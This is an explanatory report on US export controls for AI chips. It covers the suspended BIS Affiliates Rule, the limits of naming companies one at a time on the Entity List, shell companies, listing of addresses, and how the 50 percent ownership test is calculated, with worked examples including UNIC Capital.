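# Shell companies, nominee owners and the 50 percent ownership rule in chip export enforcement

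## Export licences, the Entity List and the suspended ownership rule

The United States restricts exports of goods and technology that could help a foreign military or otherwise harm American security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls, including those on chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign parties that cannot receive US-controlled goods without a licence, which BIS often refuses. Until September 2025, these restrictions did not apply to a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. BIS then introduced a 50 percent ownership rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade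 truce with China.

A listed company can, however, rearrange its ownership by placing shares with a nominee owner, a person or company that holds them in its own name for someone else. It can also buy through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own, or through a front, which buys in its own name for a barred party and may have no ownership tie to that party. How much an ownership test can achieve against these arrangements, especially for AI chips, depends first on which goods and buyers the law already covers.

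### What a licence is and who needs one

An export licence is permission from BIS for a shipment that the rules would otherwise forbid. Many goods don't need one, and the seller, or exporter, has to work out whether a given sale does. *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, published by BIS, lists the facts that determine this: the item's classification, its final destination, the end user (the party that will actually use it) and the purpose.

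US export rules continue to apply to American-made goods after they leave the country, however often they change hands. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within a single foreign country. Suppose an American manufacturer sells a machine to a dealer in Singapore, which is an export. The dealer sells it to a firm in Thailand, which is a reexport, and the Thai firm later passes it to another company in Thailand, which is an in-country transfer. Each step may need its own licence, and each seller has to check. The rules also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content or are made with certain American technology or software. BIS can fine a foreign company that breaks the rules or cut it off from US exports.

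### Controls on items and controls on names

A sale can need a licence because of the item or because of the buyer's name, and accounts of the chip controls often fail to distinguish between these reasons.

Advanced AI chips need a licence because of what they are and where the buyer is based. The control, which BIS restated in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies whenever the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in one of a group of countries under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the control does not depend on the buyer's name, a seller needs a licence to supply even a Chinese start-up unknown to American officials. Since 19 November 2026 advanced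 chips have also needed a licence when they go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American ultimate parent.

The Entity List identifies parties by name. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and has since widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury can add a party by majority vote if it has reasonable cause based on specific facts. It must vote unanimously to remove one.

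For most parties on the Entity List, a seller needs a licence to supply anything under BIS's jurisdiction, including the catch-all class of widely traded consumer and industrial products that almost any other buyer can receive without one. Some entries cover fewer goods. The requirement applies whether the listed party is the end user, the purchaser or the freight forwarder. BIS most commonly reviews these licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which it updated on the day the suspension of the Affiliates Rule began.

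The Affiliates Rule changed only the controls on named parties, not those on chips. Its suspension therefore did not let Chinese companies buy advanced AI chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence, which sellers needed before the rule and still need. The rule mainly added coverage of other goods. Its effect on chips was narrower, though probably not nil. It would have covered less powerful chips that fall outside the item control, and subsidiaries of listed companies based outside the embargoed countries. It would also have applied the listed owner's licence review policy, which might be stricter than the one BIS would otherwise use.

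### The legally distinct standard

The legally distinct standard, which the Affiliates Rule replaced, is in force again while the rule is suspended. Under this standard, a listing covers the listed company and whatever is legally part of it, but not a separately incorporated company, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS lists that company by name.

For example, a Chinese machinery maker whose Entity List entry covers all goods under US jurisdiction might wholly own a company incorporated in Malaysia. Under the legally distinct standard, the parent's listing does not require an American supplier to get a licence to sell ordinary industrial pumps to the Malaysian company, provided the pumps really are for that company. The supplier would need a licence if the Malaysian operation were a branch office, because a branch is part of the listed company. Under the Affiliates Rule, the supplier would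 also need one to sell to the subsidiary.

None of this would matter if the supplier were selling advanced AI chips. Those would have needed a licence throughout because the ultimate parent is in China, and since November 2026 they would also have needed one for delivery to Malaysia.

Kharon (2025), which sells ownership-screening data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, describes a case inside China. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large technology conglomerate, in March 2023. One Inspur subsidiary was not on the list then, and tender documents show it still receiving Western chipmaking equipment in the summer of 2024, including a vacuum deposition machine from a Californian firm. In a 2021 bid, the same subsidiary had supplied a laser diode to an institute of the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, which BIS had listed the year before. Kharon does not show that any of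 the equipment went on to Inspur. Under the legally distinct standard, suppliers could still sell to the subsidiary for its own use despite Inspur's listing.

### Six weeks in force, then a truce

BIS argued against the old standard in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the Federal Register notice that published the Affiliates Rule. Officials feared that listed companies would create new foreign companies to escape their listings, and that BIS would have to issue a new rule for each one. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically restricted any foreign company in which listed companies together hold 50 percent or more, directly or through other firms. Owners on the related Military End-User List, and certain owners under Treasury sanctions, counted in the same way.

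On 9 October China announced a large expansion of its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, some of which it had first restricted in April 2025. The new measures also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The dates alone do not prove that China was responding to the Affiliates Rule, but the later settlement linked the two measures. After President Trump and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and China agreed to suspend the October controls, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their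 suppliers.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule began on 10 November 2025. BIS withdrew every change the rule had made and scheduled them all to return a year later unless it extended the suspension (Federal Register, 2025).

On 23 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run to 10 January 2027, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). On 9 November BIS published its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January. China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls to that date the same day. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presented the American and Chinese extensions as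 matching steps. China's suspension of a near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States runs slightly longer. The commerce ministry extended it on 24 November to 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

The Affiliates Rule was still suspended in early December 2026 and will return in January if BIS does nothing. BIS could also restore it sooner with a short notice, as Squire Patton Boggs pointed out in 2025. The firm predicted then that the rule might continue to serve as a bargaining chip, and the 2026 extension, timed to the truce, fits that prediction well. The rule may also change after it returns, because BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent and has deferred considering the comments until a later rulemaking.

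There is very little direct evidence of how companies respond to the rule, because it was in force for only 42 days, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. Throughout that time, a temporary general licence from BIS, due to run until 28 November, allowed certain dealings with newly covered companies. A company on the Entity List that meant to sell down its stake in a subsidiary, or move the shares to a friendly holder, had hardly any time to do so before the suspension removed the need.

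Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, gives some signs of how sellers reacted. It mentions companies compiling ownership data on their customers, declining business with firms the rule covered and writing audit rights into contracts with distributors, though this is a lawyer's impression without figures. BIS forecast that a year's suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications. However, an exporter who expects a refusal may well drop the customer instead of applying, and that count would not include the lost sale. Evidence about evasion therefore has to come mostly from elsewhere, chiefly from the older 50 percent rule of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions and whose threshold BIS copied.

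### What still binds exporters

The item controls on AI chips apply in full while the ownership rule is suspended, as do the restrictions on listed companies, their branches and certain listed addresses. BIS lists an address when it sees a high risk of diversion there. Diversion occurs when goods pass, after a sale that looked lawful, to a buyer or country for which the seller needed a licence and had none. The licence requirement applies if any purchaser, consignee or end user is at such an address, whatever its name.

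BIS warns in its FAQs that a company that "acts as an agent, a front, or a shell company" to get a listed company what that company could not lawfully buy is probably breaking the law, even if the two are unaffiliated. The suspension of the ownership rule does not affect this warning, which applies regardless of who owns the front. Banks also risk liability if they finance a shipment knowing that it violates the controls.

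Exporters must also look into red flags, or signs of possible diversion, before shipping. The law firms Blank Rome and Fenwick both say that an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is still a red flag. Kharon adds that two earlier pieces of official guidance remain relevant. The first is a May 2023 alert about layered shell companies from BIS and the Treasury's financial-crime unit. The second is BIS's May 2025 guidance on advanced chips, which treats opaque corporate structures as a possible attempt to hide the beneficial owner, the person who actually benefits from or controls the ownership.

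The duty to investigate is nonetheless weaker than it was during those 42 days, when the Affiliates Rule required an exporter to find out who owned its customer. An exporter that knew a listed company held a stake in its customer, but could not establish how large, had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception. BIS could penalise a mistake without proving that the exporter knew of it. BIS now only encourages extra checks on an unlisted subsidiary, to confirm that it is legally separate and that the goods are not meant for its parent. The American pump supplier breaks no rule today merely by failing to ask who owns the Malaysian company. It does break the rules if the pumps were really for the parent, and the violation is more serious if it had reason to know.

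## Why naming companies one at a time falls behind

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS can extend a listing to a subsidiary such as the Malaysian pump buyer only by naming the subsidiary too. The owner can then register another company, which BIS has to find and name in turn. People who work on export controls usually call this "whack-a-mole". The term fits shell companies well but is less apt for chipmakers, which need years to build a factory. Much of the published evidence on unlisted subsidiaries concerns chipmakers and other large technology groups.

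### How BIS lists a company

BIS sets out the procedure for listing a company in Supplement No. 5 to Part 744 of its regulations. The interagency End-User Review Committee decides on listings. Any member department can send a proposal to the chair, who comes from Commerce. The chair circulates the proposal, and the members decide by majority vote within 30 days unless they all agree to postpone. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board above that, and finally to the President. BIS then drafts the amendment and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

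Reasonable cause is a much lower standard than the one a prosecutor has to meet, and a significant risk of future involvement in harmful activities is enough. The committee doesn't have to show that the company broke US export law or even handled American goods. But someone has to assemble facts about each company, and the procedure sets no limit on how long that takes. The 30 days begin only when the chair circulates a finished proposal.

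BIS can publish a listing quickly because it does not have to give advance notice or invite public comments. The listings in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on 25 March 2025, three days before BIS published them. Drafting a listing can still be laborious. In that notice, the entry for one server maker, Inspur Electronic Information, lists eight aliases and 19 addresses. Three of the addresses have the same city and street number, on a road that BIS variously calls Inspur Road, Wave Road and Langchao Road.

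Registering a company in Hong Kong takes far less time and work than listing one. According to *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, the founder picks a name and a type of company, files an incorporation form with the articles of association and a registration notice, and collects two certificates. A foreigner can own all of the company and be its only director without living in Hong Kong. The whole process can take less than 48 hours, so the committee's voting period alone can last 15 times as long as a registration. The difference in effort is harder to measure, but the founder only fills in forms, while a listing takes an investigation, a vote by several departments and a published rule. In the Federal Register notice of the Affiliates Rule, BIS wrote that it had spent "substantial efforts" on the tactics listed companies used to get around their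 listings.

Using trade data, StateWatch identified 55 Hong Kong companies that exported at least $55 million of sanctioned goods to Russia between the start of 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 38 percent were founded after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Nearly a third of the 55 were already under sanctions, but most of those founded in 2023 and 2024 were not. These findings are consistent with the idea that a young company can trade for a year or two before any government names it, although they concern Russia's suppliers and sanctions in general and are not direct evidence about Chinese buyers of chips.

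### Subsidiaries that stayed off the list

BIS listed Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a leading Chinese chipmaker, and ten of its subsidiaries in December 2020, and added two more subsidiaries in 2024. In July 2025 The Wire China, a business news publication, reported that several of SMIC's largest subsidiaries were still unlisted. SMIC had incorporated two of them, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, after its own listing, and a third, with $5 billion, a few days before it.

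Registered capital is the money a Chinese company's owners have committed to invest in it, so these figures indicate the size of the subsidiaries, not how much American equipment they bought. The dates do not prove evasion either, since an expanding chipmaker needs new companies for new factories whether or not it is blacklisted. Still, more than four years after the listing, billions of dollars' worth of SMIC's business was in companies the listing did not cover.

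Kharon, which sells ownership-screening data, gives smaller and faster examples. In October 2023, BIS listed the AI chip developer Shanghai Biren Technology and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Biren then formed two more, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology and Shanghai Aoyan Technology, and a year and a half later neither faced any US restrictions. Both had registered chip design as a business activity, and one had also registered the import and export of technology. Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models, set up a wholly owned subsidiary barely five weeks after its own listing. The subsidiary had paid-in capital of 450 million yuan (about $63 million) and shared some of Zhipu's leaders.

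Kharon argues that these subsidiaries could buy American technology for their parent companies. It bases this on timing and the subsidiaries' lines of business, not on evidence of a purchase. The separate control on advanced AI chips covered the subsidiaries anyway.

The evidence about Inspur is stronger because it comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On 25 March 2025, BIS listed six Inspur Group subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, just over two years after it listed the parent. BIS said the six had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods. It gave no dates, so some of this activity may have come before the parent's listing.

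BIS could have named Inspur Electronic Information, a well-established server maker, in 2023, so the delay had little to do with how quickly a company can register. A listing can also be incomplete from its first day. In September 2025, BIS listed Shanghai Suochen, an engineering-software company, and one direct subsidiary. Kharon found that several companies a further step down the ownership chain stayed off the list, though they had done business with Chinese military customers for years.

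Some of the delay may reflect caution. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under President Biden, gave the best argument against automatic coverage at an event reported by The Wire China. He said that goods going to one division of a company may threaten national security while goods going to another do not. SMIC, for instance, wholly owns two private schools, one of which employs 300 teachers. The Affiliates Rule covers the schools as well as the factories unless the committee grants an exclusion. Axelrod nonetheless told a Kharon (2025) webinar that the lack of a 50 percent rule frustrated BIS because a listed company could easily set up another subsidiary.

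Huawei has the longest record, with more than 140 subsidiaries listed by BIS since 2019. Berman and Chen, writing in The Wire China in the week the Affiliates Rule appeared, reported that another 131 majority-owned Huawei subsidiaries were still free of Entity List restrictions in the summer of 2025. The figure comes from WireScreen, the publication's sister company, which sells corporate-ownership data. It may include SMIC subsidiaries, because The Wire China's July article, also using WireScreen data, gave "more than 130" as the total for Huawei and SMIC together. If all 131 belong to Huawei, six years of listing had covered only about half of the Huawei subsidiaries that BIS might have wanted to reach.

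The law firm Troutman notes that the limits of entity-by-entity listing allowed "quite a bit of business" with listed groups to continue.

### How many companies a 50 percent rule adds

WireScreen (2025) made the most specific estimate three weeks after the Affiliates Rule took effect. In its ownership database as of 18 October 2025, it found more than 20,000 Chinese companies in which listed or sanctioned parties together held 50 percent or more. That is about fifteen times the number of China-related parties on the Entity List, which was roughly 1,300.

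That total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration and so cannot buy anything. The rule therefore adds fewer working businesses than the total, possibly far fewer. WireScreen also found that only about a third of listed companies had any active subsidiary above the threshold.

Kharon had made a broader and vaguer estimate before the rule appeared. Starting from the 3,396 parties then on the Entity List, it counted "thousands" of majority-owned subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Most were in Russia and China, but hundreds were in trading and financial centres such as Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and almost none had appeared on a government list. The two estimates are compatible, but neither confirms the other, because WireScreen counted only Chinese companies and included defunct ones, while Kharon counted worldwide and gave no exact total. Both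 firms sell the screening services that such a rule makes necessary.

BIS expected the rule to produce 245 licence applications a year, or about one for every 80 companies on WireScreen's list. The number may be low partly because exporters would drop some customers rather than apply for a licence, but perhaps most of the companies buy nothing that needs one. Either way, the rule can cover 20,000 more companies without closing 20,000 routes for diversion.

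### A model of formation and delay

A simple model shows why BIS can list companies steadily and never catch up. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates:

*active unlisted companies = companies formed per month × months before BIS lists each one*

Suppose listed groups and their helpers form ten companies a month, and BIS lists each one 14 months later. At any moment, the 140 companies formed in the past 14 months are active and unlisted. That total doesn't fall, even though BIS lists companies as fast as the groups form them. Cutting the delay to seven months would reduce the total to 70, but the groups could bring it back to 140 by forming 20 companies a month.

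The real values are unknown. Berman and Chen report that almost 1,000 Chinese companies were added to the Entity List over eight years, or about ten a month, but that figure includes parent companies and businesses with no listed relative. A 14-month delay is shorter than the delays for Biren and Inspur, although researchers chose those cases partly because BIS had been slow.

The model also optimistically assumes that BIS eventually finds every company. If BIS never found three of the ten, and each of those three stayed in business for five years, they would add 180 companies to the total (three a month for 60 months), while the other seven would add 98. Halving the listing delay would remove only 49 of these 278 companies. Faster listing helps little with companies that BIS has not identified, and BIS has limited staff to identify them.

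An automatic ownership rule, by contrast, covers a majority-owned subsidiary from the day it is registered. If, in the first version of the model, six of the ten new companies each month are majority-owned by listed companies and the other four are fronts with no listed majority owner, then the 140 unlisted companies consist of 84 subsidiaries and 56 fronts. The rule covers all 84 subsidiaries but none of the 56 fronts.

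Listed companies can also adapt by keeping their stakes in new subsidiaries below the threshold, for instance by placing shares with nominee owners. If they do this for two of the six new subsidiaries each month, the number of uncovered companies gradually climbs from 56 back to 84. It could go higher if BIS takes longer to prove a hidden connection than to look up a subsidiary.

On the day it listed the Inspur subsidiaries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also listed four other companies, including the computer manufacturer Nettrix. According to BIS, the four had provided significant manufacturing capabilities to Sugon, a supercomputer maker it had listed almost six years earlier, in 2019. BIS listed them for that work and for their part in developing Chinese supercomputers, not for who owned them. An ownership rule covers such a supplier only if listed companies own at least half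 of it.

Sellers may not notice that the ownership rule automatically covers a buyer. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that the government's consolidated screening list, which many exporters check by name, would no longer show every company subject to Entity List restrictions. A search for a new subsidiary would find no match, even though the restrictions applied from its first day. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the government was expecting a great deal of checking that industry could not yet do. BIS said it might still add some affiliates to the Entity List to make compliance easier. Those listings would help sellers identify restricted companies, but a delay in listing a majority-owned subsidiary would no longer leave it free to buy.

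### Listing addresses instead of names

In June 2024 BIS tried another way to reach shell companies, by listing the office addresses they use. *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) gives its reasons. A shell company has few assets besides cash and no staff or reputation to protect, so its owners lose little by dissolving it after a listing and starting another. But they still need a mailing address and a registered address, which they usually get from a business that provides company services to many clients. BIS had noticed some addresses recurring on its lists under different company names.

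The US Bureau of Industry and Security had generally avoided listing the service providers by name, because their names do not appear on export documents and sellers may never learn them. Instead, it listed eight addresses in Hong Kong, with a presumption of denial for licence applications involving any company that uses them. The presumption still applies if a company dissolves and re-forms under a new name at the same address.

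BIS also wanted to put pressure on the service providers. It warns them in its guidance that a listing binds the provider and every customer who uses the address, including those who have done nothing wrong. A provider that wants to keep its honest clients therefore has a reason to screen the others. BIS added more addresses that August (Federal Register, 2024) and another four in November (*Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024).

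Listing addresses has clear limits. Most of the original eight entries, which BIS set out in *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024), specify a single room, flat or office. Two cover different offices in the Ho King Commercial Centre, and two more cover overlapping sets of rooms on one floor of Hollywood Plaza. BIS tells exporters to ignore small differences of spelling or format, so that "Suite 3, 4/F" matches "Room 03, 4th Floor", and to treat doubtful cases as matches. This helps with sloppy or disguised paperwork, but a shell company can still rent a room in another building.

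The first address listings covered eight addresses and missed much of the trade, as a New York Times investigation showed the following month. At least four companies were operating from an apparently unoccupied office at an unlisted address, 135 Bonham Strand, where shell companies had acquired millions of restricted chips and sensors for Russian military technology companies (reprinted in The Japan Times, 2024). The New York Times examined nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods and found that more than 6,000 companies had together sent Russia almost $4 billion worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*.

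Industry officials told BIS within days that listing an address without a company name could make screening harder for sellers, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (2024). The June entries also cover fewer goods than most entries for named companies. They apply to items on the Commerce Control List, the main US schedule of controlled goods, and one other schedule, but not to every ordinary product under US jurisdiction.

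Under the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions on a listed address do not extend to a company registered elsewhere just because its majority owner is registered at that address, unless BIS has also listed the owner by name. BIS reasoned in the Federal Register that such a company might not pose the same risk merely because its parent used a particular corporate secretary. A shell company that is registered at a listed Hong Kong address but not listed by name can therefore own a buyer in another building, and neither the address listing nor the ownership rule will cover that buyer.

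## How the 50 percent ownership test is calculated

Apart from the gap around listed addresses, an exporter determines whether the Affiliates Rule covers a buyer by adding up the stakes that restricted companies hold in it. If the total is 50 percent or more, the buyer faces the same restrictions as its listed owners. Deciding which stakes to add is hard when a listed company holds some of its shares through other firms. BIS took its method from the Treasury, and the results can differ from those of ordinary shareholding calculations. The method covers some companies in which a listed owner has only a quarter of the economic interest, and it appears to miss others in which a listed owner could have more than nine tenths. The rule will return in this form if BIS lets the suspension lapse.

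### Adding up the listed owners

BIS works through an example in the Federal Register notice. Company A and Company B are both on the Entity List. A holds 35 percent of Company C and B holds 15 percent:

*35 + 15 = 50*

The rule therefore covers C, although BIS has never named it and neither owner has a majority. A and B need not be connected. Because the threshold is 50 percent or more, the rule also covers a joint venture split evenly between a listed Chinese company and an American company. If the Chinese partner holds 49.9 percent, the rule doesn't cover the venture unless another listed company holds at least 0.1 percent.

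BIS adds together the stakes of owners on different lists. *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk, gives the example of a company owned 30 percent by a party on the Entity List and 20 percent by a party on the Military End-User List, for a total of 50 percent. OFAC's rule is narrower on this point, because OFAC does not add the stakes of owners whose assets it has frozen to those of owners under lighter sanctions. An exporter that already screens customers for OFAC's purposes therefore can't simply reuse those totals for BIS.

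Once restricted owners together hold at least 50 percent of a company, it is subject to the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them. In BIS's example, A owns 35 percent of C and B owns 15 percent. A's entry requires a licence for everything under US jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial. B's entry requires one only for goods on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews those applications case by case. C is subject to A's terms, and would be even if the stakes were reversed, because BIS ignores how the 50 percent is divided. By the same logic, an owner with 1 percent can determine the restrictions on a company in which a more lightly restricted owner holds 49 percent.

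This matters most for foreign-made goods. Some Entity List entries carry a numbered footnote that extends US jurisdiction to certain products made abroad with American technology or software, and different footnotes cover different products. If an owner with one footnote holds 35 percent of a company and an owner with another holds 15 percent, an exporter has to check its product against the criteria of both footnotes. Grigg (2025) makes the same point in *BIS issues “Affiliates Rule,” aka the BIS 50%-Rule* about an owner whose stake is well below half.

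Licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a licence, work in a similar way. JSC Integral, a listed company involved with the International Space Station, can receive some goods under an exception for government programmes, and so can a company it half owns. But if that company has a second listed owner that is not eligible for the exception, it cannot receive goods under the exception either.

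BIS then extends its example to Company D, in which C holds a 50 percent stake. Because C is now a covered company, the rule treats that stake as if a listed company held it. The rule therefore covers D too, on the same strict terms as A, even though A's economic share of D is only 17.5 percent (half of its 35 percent stake in C) and B's is 7.5 percent.

The whole test reduces to one sum, which an exporter applies to each company in the ownership chain, starting at the top:

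*listed share of a company = total of the direct stakes of all its listed or covered owners*

A covered owner's stake counts in full at the next level. A stake held by an owner that is neither listed nor covered counts as zero, even if a listed company owns a large part of that owner.

### Why the listed share differs from the economic share

An investor would calculate indirect ownership by multiplying down the chain. Suppose listed company A holds 50 percent of B, and B holds 50 percent of C. A's economic share of C, meaning the part of C's value that ultimately belongs to A, is a quarter:

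*0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25*

The rule still covers C because A's 50 percent stake makes B a covered company, and B's 50 percent stake in C then counts in full. Davis Polk calls this a "light switch" principle, since a company is either restricted or not. If C owned 50 percent of a fourth company, A's economic share of that company would be only 12.5 percent, but the rule would still cover it.

The same principle can work in the listed company's favour. Suppose A holds 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C directly, while B holds the other 60 percent of C. Multiplying through gives A well over half of C:

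*0.40 + (0.49 × 0.60) = 0.694*

Yet OFAC would not treat C as restricted. OFAC defines indirect ownership as ownership through companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned owners. A holds less than half of B, so B is not restricted and its 60 percent stake in C does not count. That leaves only A's direct 40 percent, which is below the 50 percent threshold.

*OFAC Calculation Indirect Ownership 50 Rule*, a specialist note on sanctions.org, describes OFAC's method of calculating indirect ownership as "extremely idiosyncratic". In its example, a sanctioned person owns 10 percent of one company, which owns 80 percent of another. Multiplying the two stakes would give the sanctioned person 8 percent of the second company, but under OFAC's definition the indirect stake is zero.

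In principle the gap can grow much wider. Suppose an outside investor holds 51 percent of a first company and A holds 49 percent. The first company holds 51 percent of a second, the second holds 51 percent of a third, and the third holds 51 percent of a fourth, with A taking the remaining 49 percent each time. The outsider's economic share roughly halves at every step:

*0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.068*

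Although A holds about 93 percent of the economic interest in the fourth company, its listed share is 49 percent at every level, so OFAC's method leaves all four companies unrestricted. This hypothetical is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the test does not measure who benefits from a company. Such a structure would look odd to anyone who traced it, and BIS can still list a company below the threshold by name.

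Whether BIS would follow OFAC completely is not quite settled. According to Davis Polk, BIS adopted the chain principle in its FAQs but did not repeat OFAC's answer for the 49, 60 and 40 percent case. The firm thinks a similar analysis is likely, because BIS said it was adopting the rule that OFAC had used for years and expected exporters to draw on that experience. The regulation also counts the stakes of listed companies and of unlisted companies "subject to restrictions based upon their ownership", which fits a level-by-level calculation. But BIS uses the word "indirectly" without defining it, and an enforcement lawyer could argue that A's 29.4 percent of C through B is indirect ownership by a listed company. An exporter with such a customer could apply for a licence. If BIS finds that listed companies own less than half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is necessary,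 and it may publish the answer for others.

### UNIC Capital

The calculation method decides the result for UNIC Capital, an investment firm that helps finance China's chipmakers. In July 2025, two months before BIS issued the rule, The Wire China reported that SMIC held 49.5 percent of UNIC. UNIC's other major shareholder was Tsinghua Unigroup, a large Chinese chip group. Wise Road Capital, an investment firm that BIS had listed in December 2024, held 12.6 percent of Unigroup. The Wire China added Wise Road's indirect interest in UNIC to SMIC's stake and calculated that listed companies held 55.7 percent, but it noted that UNIC's status would depend on how BIS defined ownership.

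The 55.7 percent total implies that Unigroup held about 49 percent of UNIC. Under the multiplying method, the 12.6 percent listed stake in Unigroup adds 6.2 percentage points (12.6 percent of 49) to the 49.5 percent listed share of UNIC. The level-by-level method cannot produce that total, because either all of Unigroup's shares in UNIC count or none do, depending on whether Unigroup is a covered company. A 12.6 percent listed stake does not make Unigroup covered, so the listed share stays at 49.5 percent. If Unigroup were covered, the listed share would be about 99 percent.

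Wise Road is a general partner, the partner that manages a fund, in eight investment funds that together hold 69.87 percent of Unigroup's parent company, Beijing Zhiguangxin. Unisplendour, a company in the Unigroup group, disclosed the parent's ownership in a draft prospectus filed in Hong Kong in December 2025, in the chapter on major shareholders (HKEXnews, *主要股東*). One of the eight funds holds 12.61 percent, which is probably the source of The Wire China's figure of 12.6 percent for Wise Road's stake in Unigroup.

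Managing a fund is different from owning it. Wise Road and its subsidiaries own 39.81 percent of the largest fund, which owns 20.04 percent of the parent. Vehicles that Wise Road owns or manages hold 38.76 percent of the fund that owns 12.61 percent of the parent. On those figures, Wise Road's ownership is too small to bring either fund under the rule. The other six funds together own only 37.22 percent of the parent, so even if Wise Road owned at least half of all six, the parent would fall short of the threshold unless other listed companies had large interests in it or its funds.

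A different chapter, HKEXnews' *與單一最大股東集團的關係*, groups only four of the funds, because Wise Road is their sole general partner. Those four hold 48.51 percent, and Unisplendour states that no shareholder or combination of shareholders controls the parent's votes or board.

| How Wise Road's interest counts | Listed share of Unigroup's parent | Listed share of UNIC | Does the rule cover UNIC? |
|---|---|---|---|
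| Multiply through, as The Wire China did | 12.6% | 55.7% | Yes |
| Level by level, counting ownership of the funds | At most 37.22% | 49.5% | No |
| Level by level, counting the four funds it alone manages | 48.51% | 49.5% | No |
| Level by level, counting all eight funds it manages | 69.87% | About 99% | Yes |

BIS says the rule covers ownership and not control, which favours the second row, so UNIC probably falls just outside the rule. However, not all the figures are current. The prospectus does not mention UNIC, and SMIC's 2025 annual report, available on the Hong Kong exchange's filing site HKEXnews, does not list UNIC as a subsidiary or material associate, so the 49.5 percent figure still depends on The Wire China's report. If SMIC has since bought another half a percentage point, the rule covers UNIC under any method.

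### Unknown percentages and minority stakes

Exporters often can't find the ownership percentages they need for the calculation, particularly for private companies. Under Red Flag 29 in BIS's guidance for exporters, an exporter that knows a company has a listed or covered owner must establish that owner's percentage. If it can't, it needs a licence on the strictest terms that apply to that owner, unless an exception is available. Knowledge includes having reason to know, so an exporter can't escape the duty by ignoring an obvious connection.

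If an exporter knows that a customer has a listed owner but can't establish the owner's percentage, the licence application has to name the owner, describe the exporter's search and explain why it failed. In *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, ArentFox Schiff asks how BIS would decide an application if its own officials couldn't establish the percentage either. The firm also notes that BIS did not specify how hard an exporter should look when nothing suggests a listed owner.

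If the exporter knows the percentage and it is below 50, the warning is milder. BIS treats a listed owner's significant minority stake, and other close ties such as overlapping board members, as red flags. The exporter should check that the goods are not going to the listed owner, but the stake alone does not require a licence. BIS also warns that it may list such a customer later. It gives no figure for "significant", so the exporter has to judge whether 10 or 20 percent calls for extra checks.

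This makes an unknown stake more restrictive than a known stake of 49.5 percent. An exporter can sell to a company like UNIC once it is satisfied about the end use. If the exporter knew only that SMIC held some shares, it would have to hold the sale until it learned the size of the stake or got a licence. A customer just below the threshold therefore has good reason to show sellers its share register.

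A single share sale can move a company from full coverage to the minority-stake warning. In June 2026 the memory chipmaker YMTC, which is on the Entity List, announced that it would sell 39 percent of its foundry unit, Wuhan Xinxin, to a local state investment company, reducing its stake from 68.2 percent to 29.2 percent, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker YMTC Cedes Control of Foundry Unit Ahead of Mega IPO* (2026). YMTC's ownership would then no longer bring Wuhan Xinxin under the rule unless other listed companies held at least another 20.8 percent. The reported reason for the sale was to streamline YMTC before its stock market listing, and the report does not connect it to export controls.

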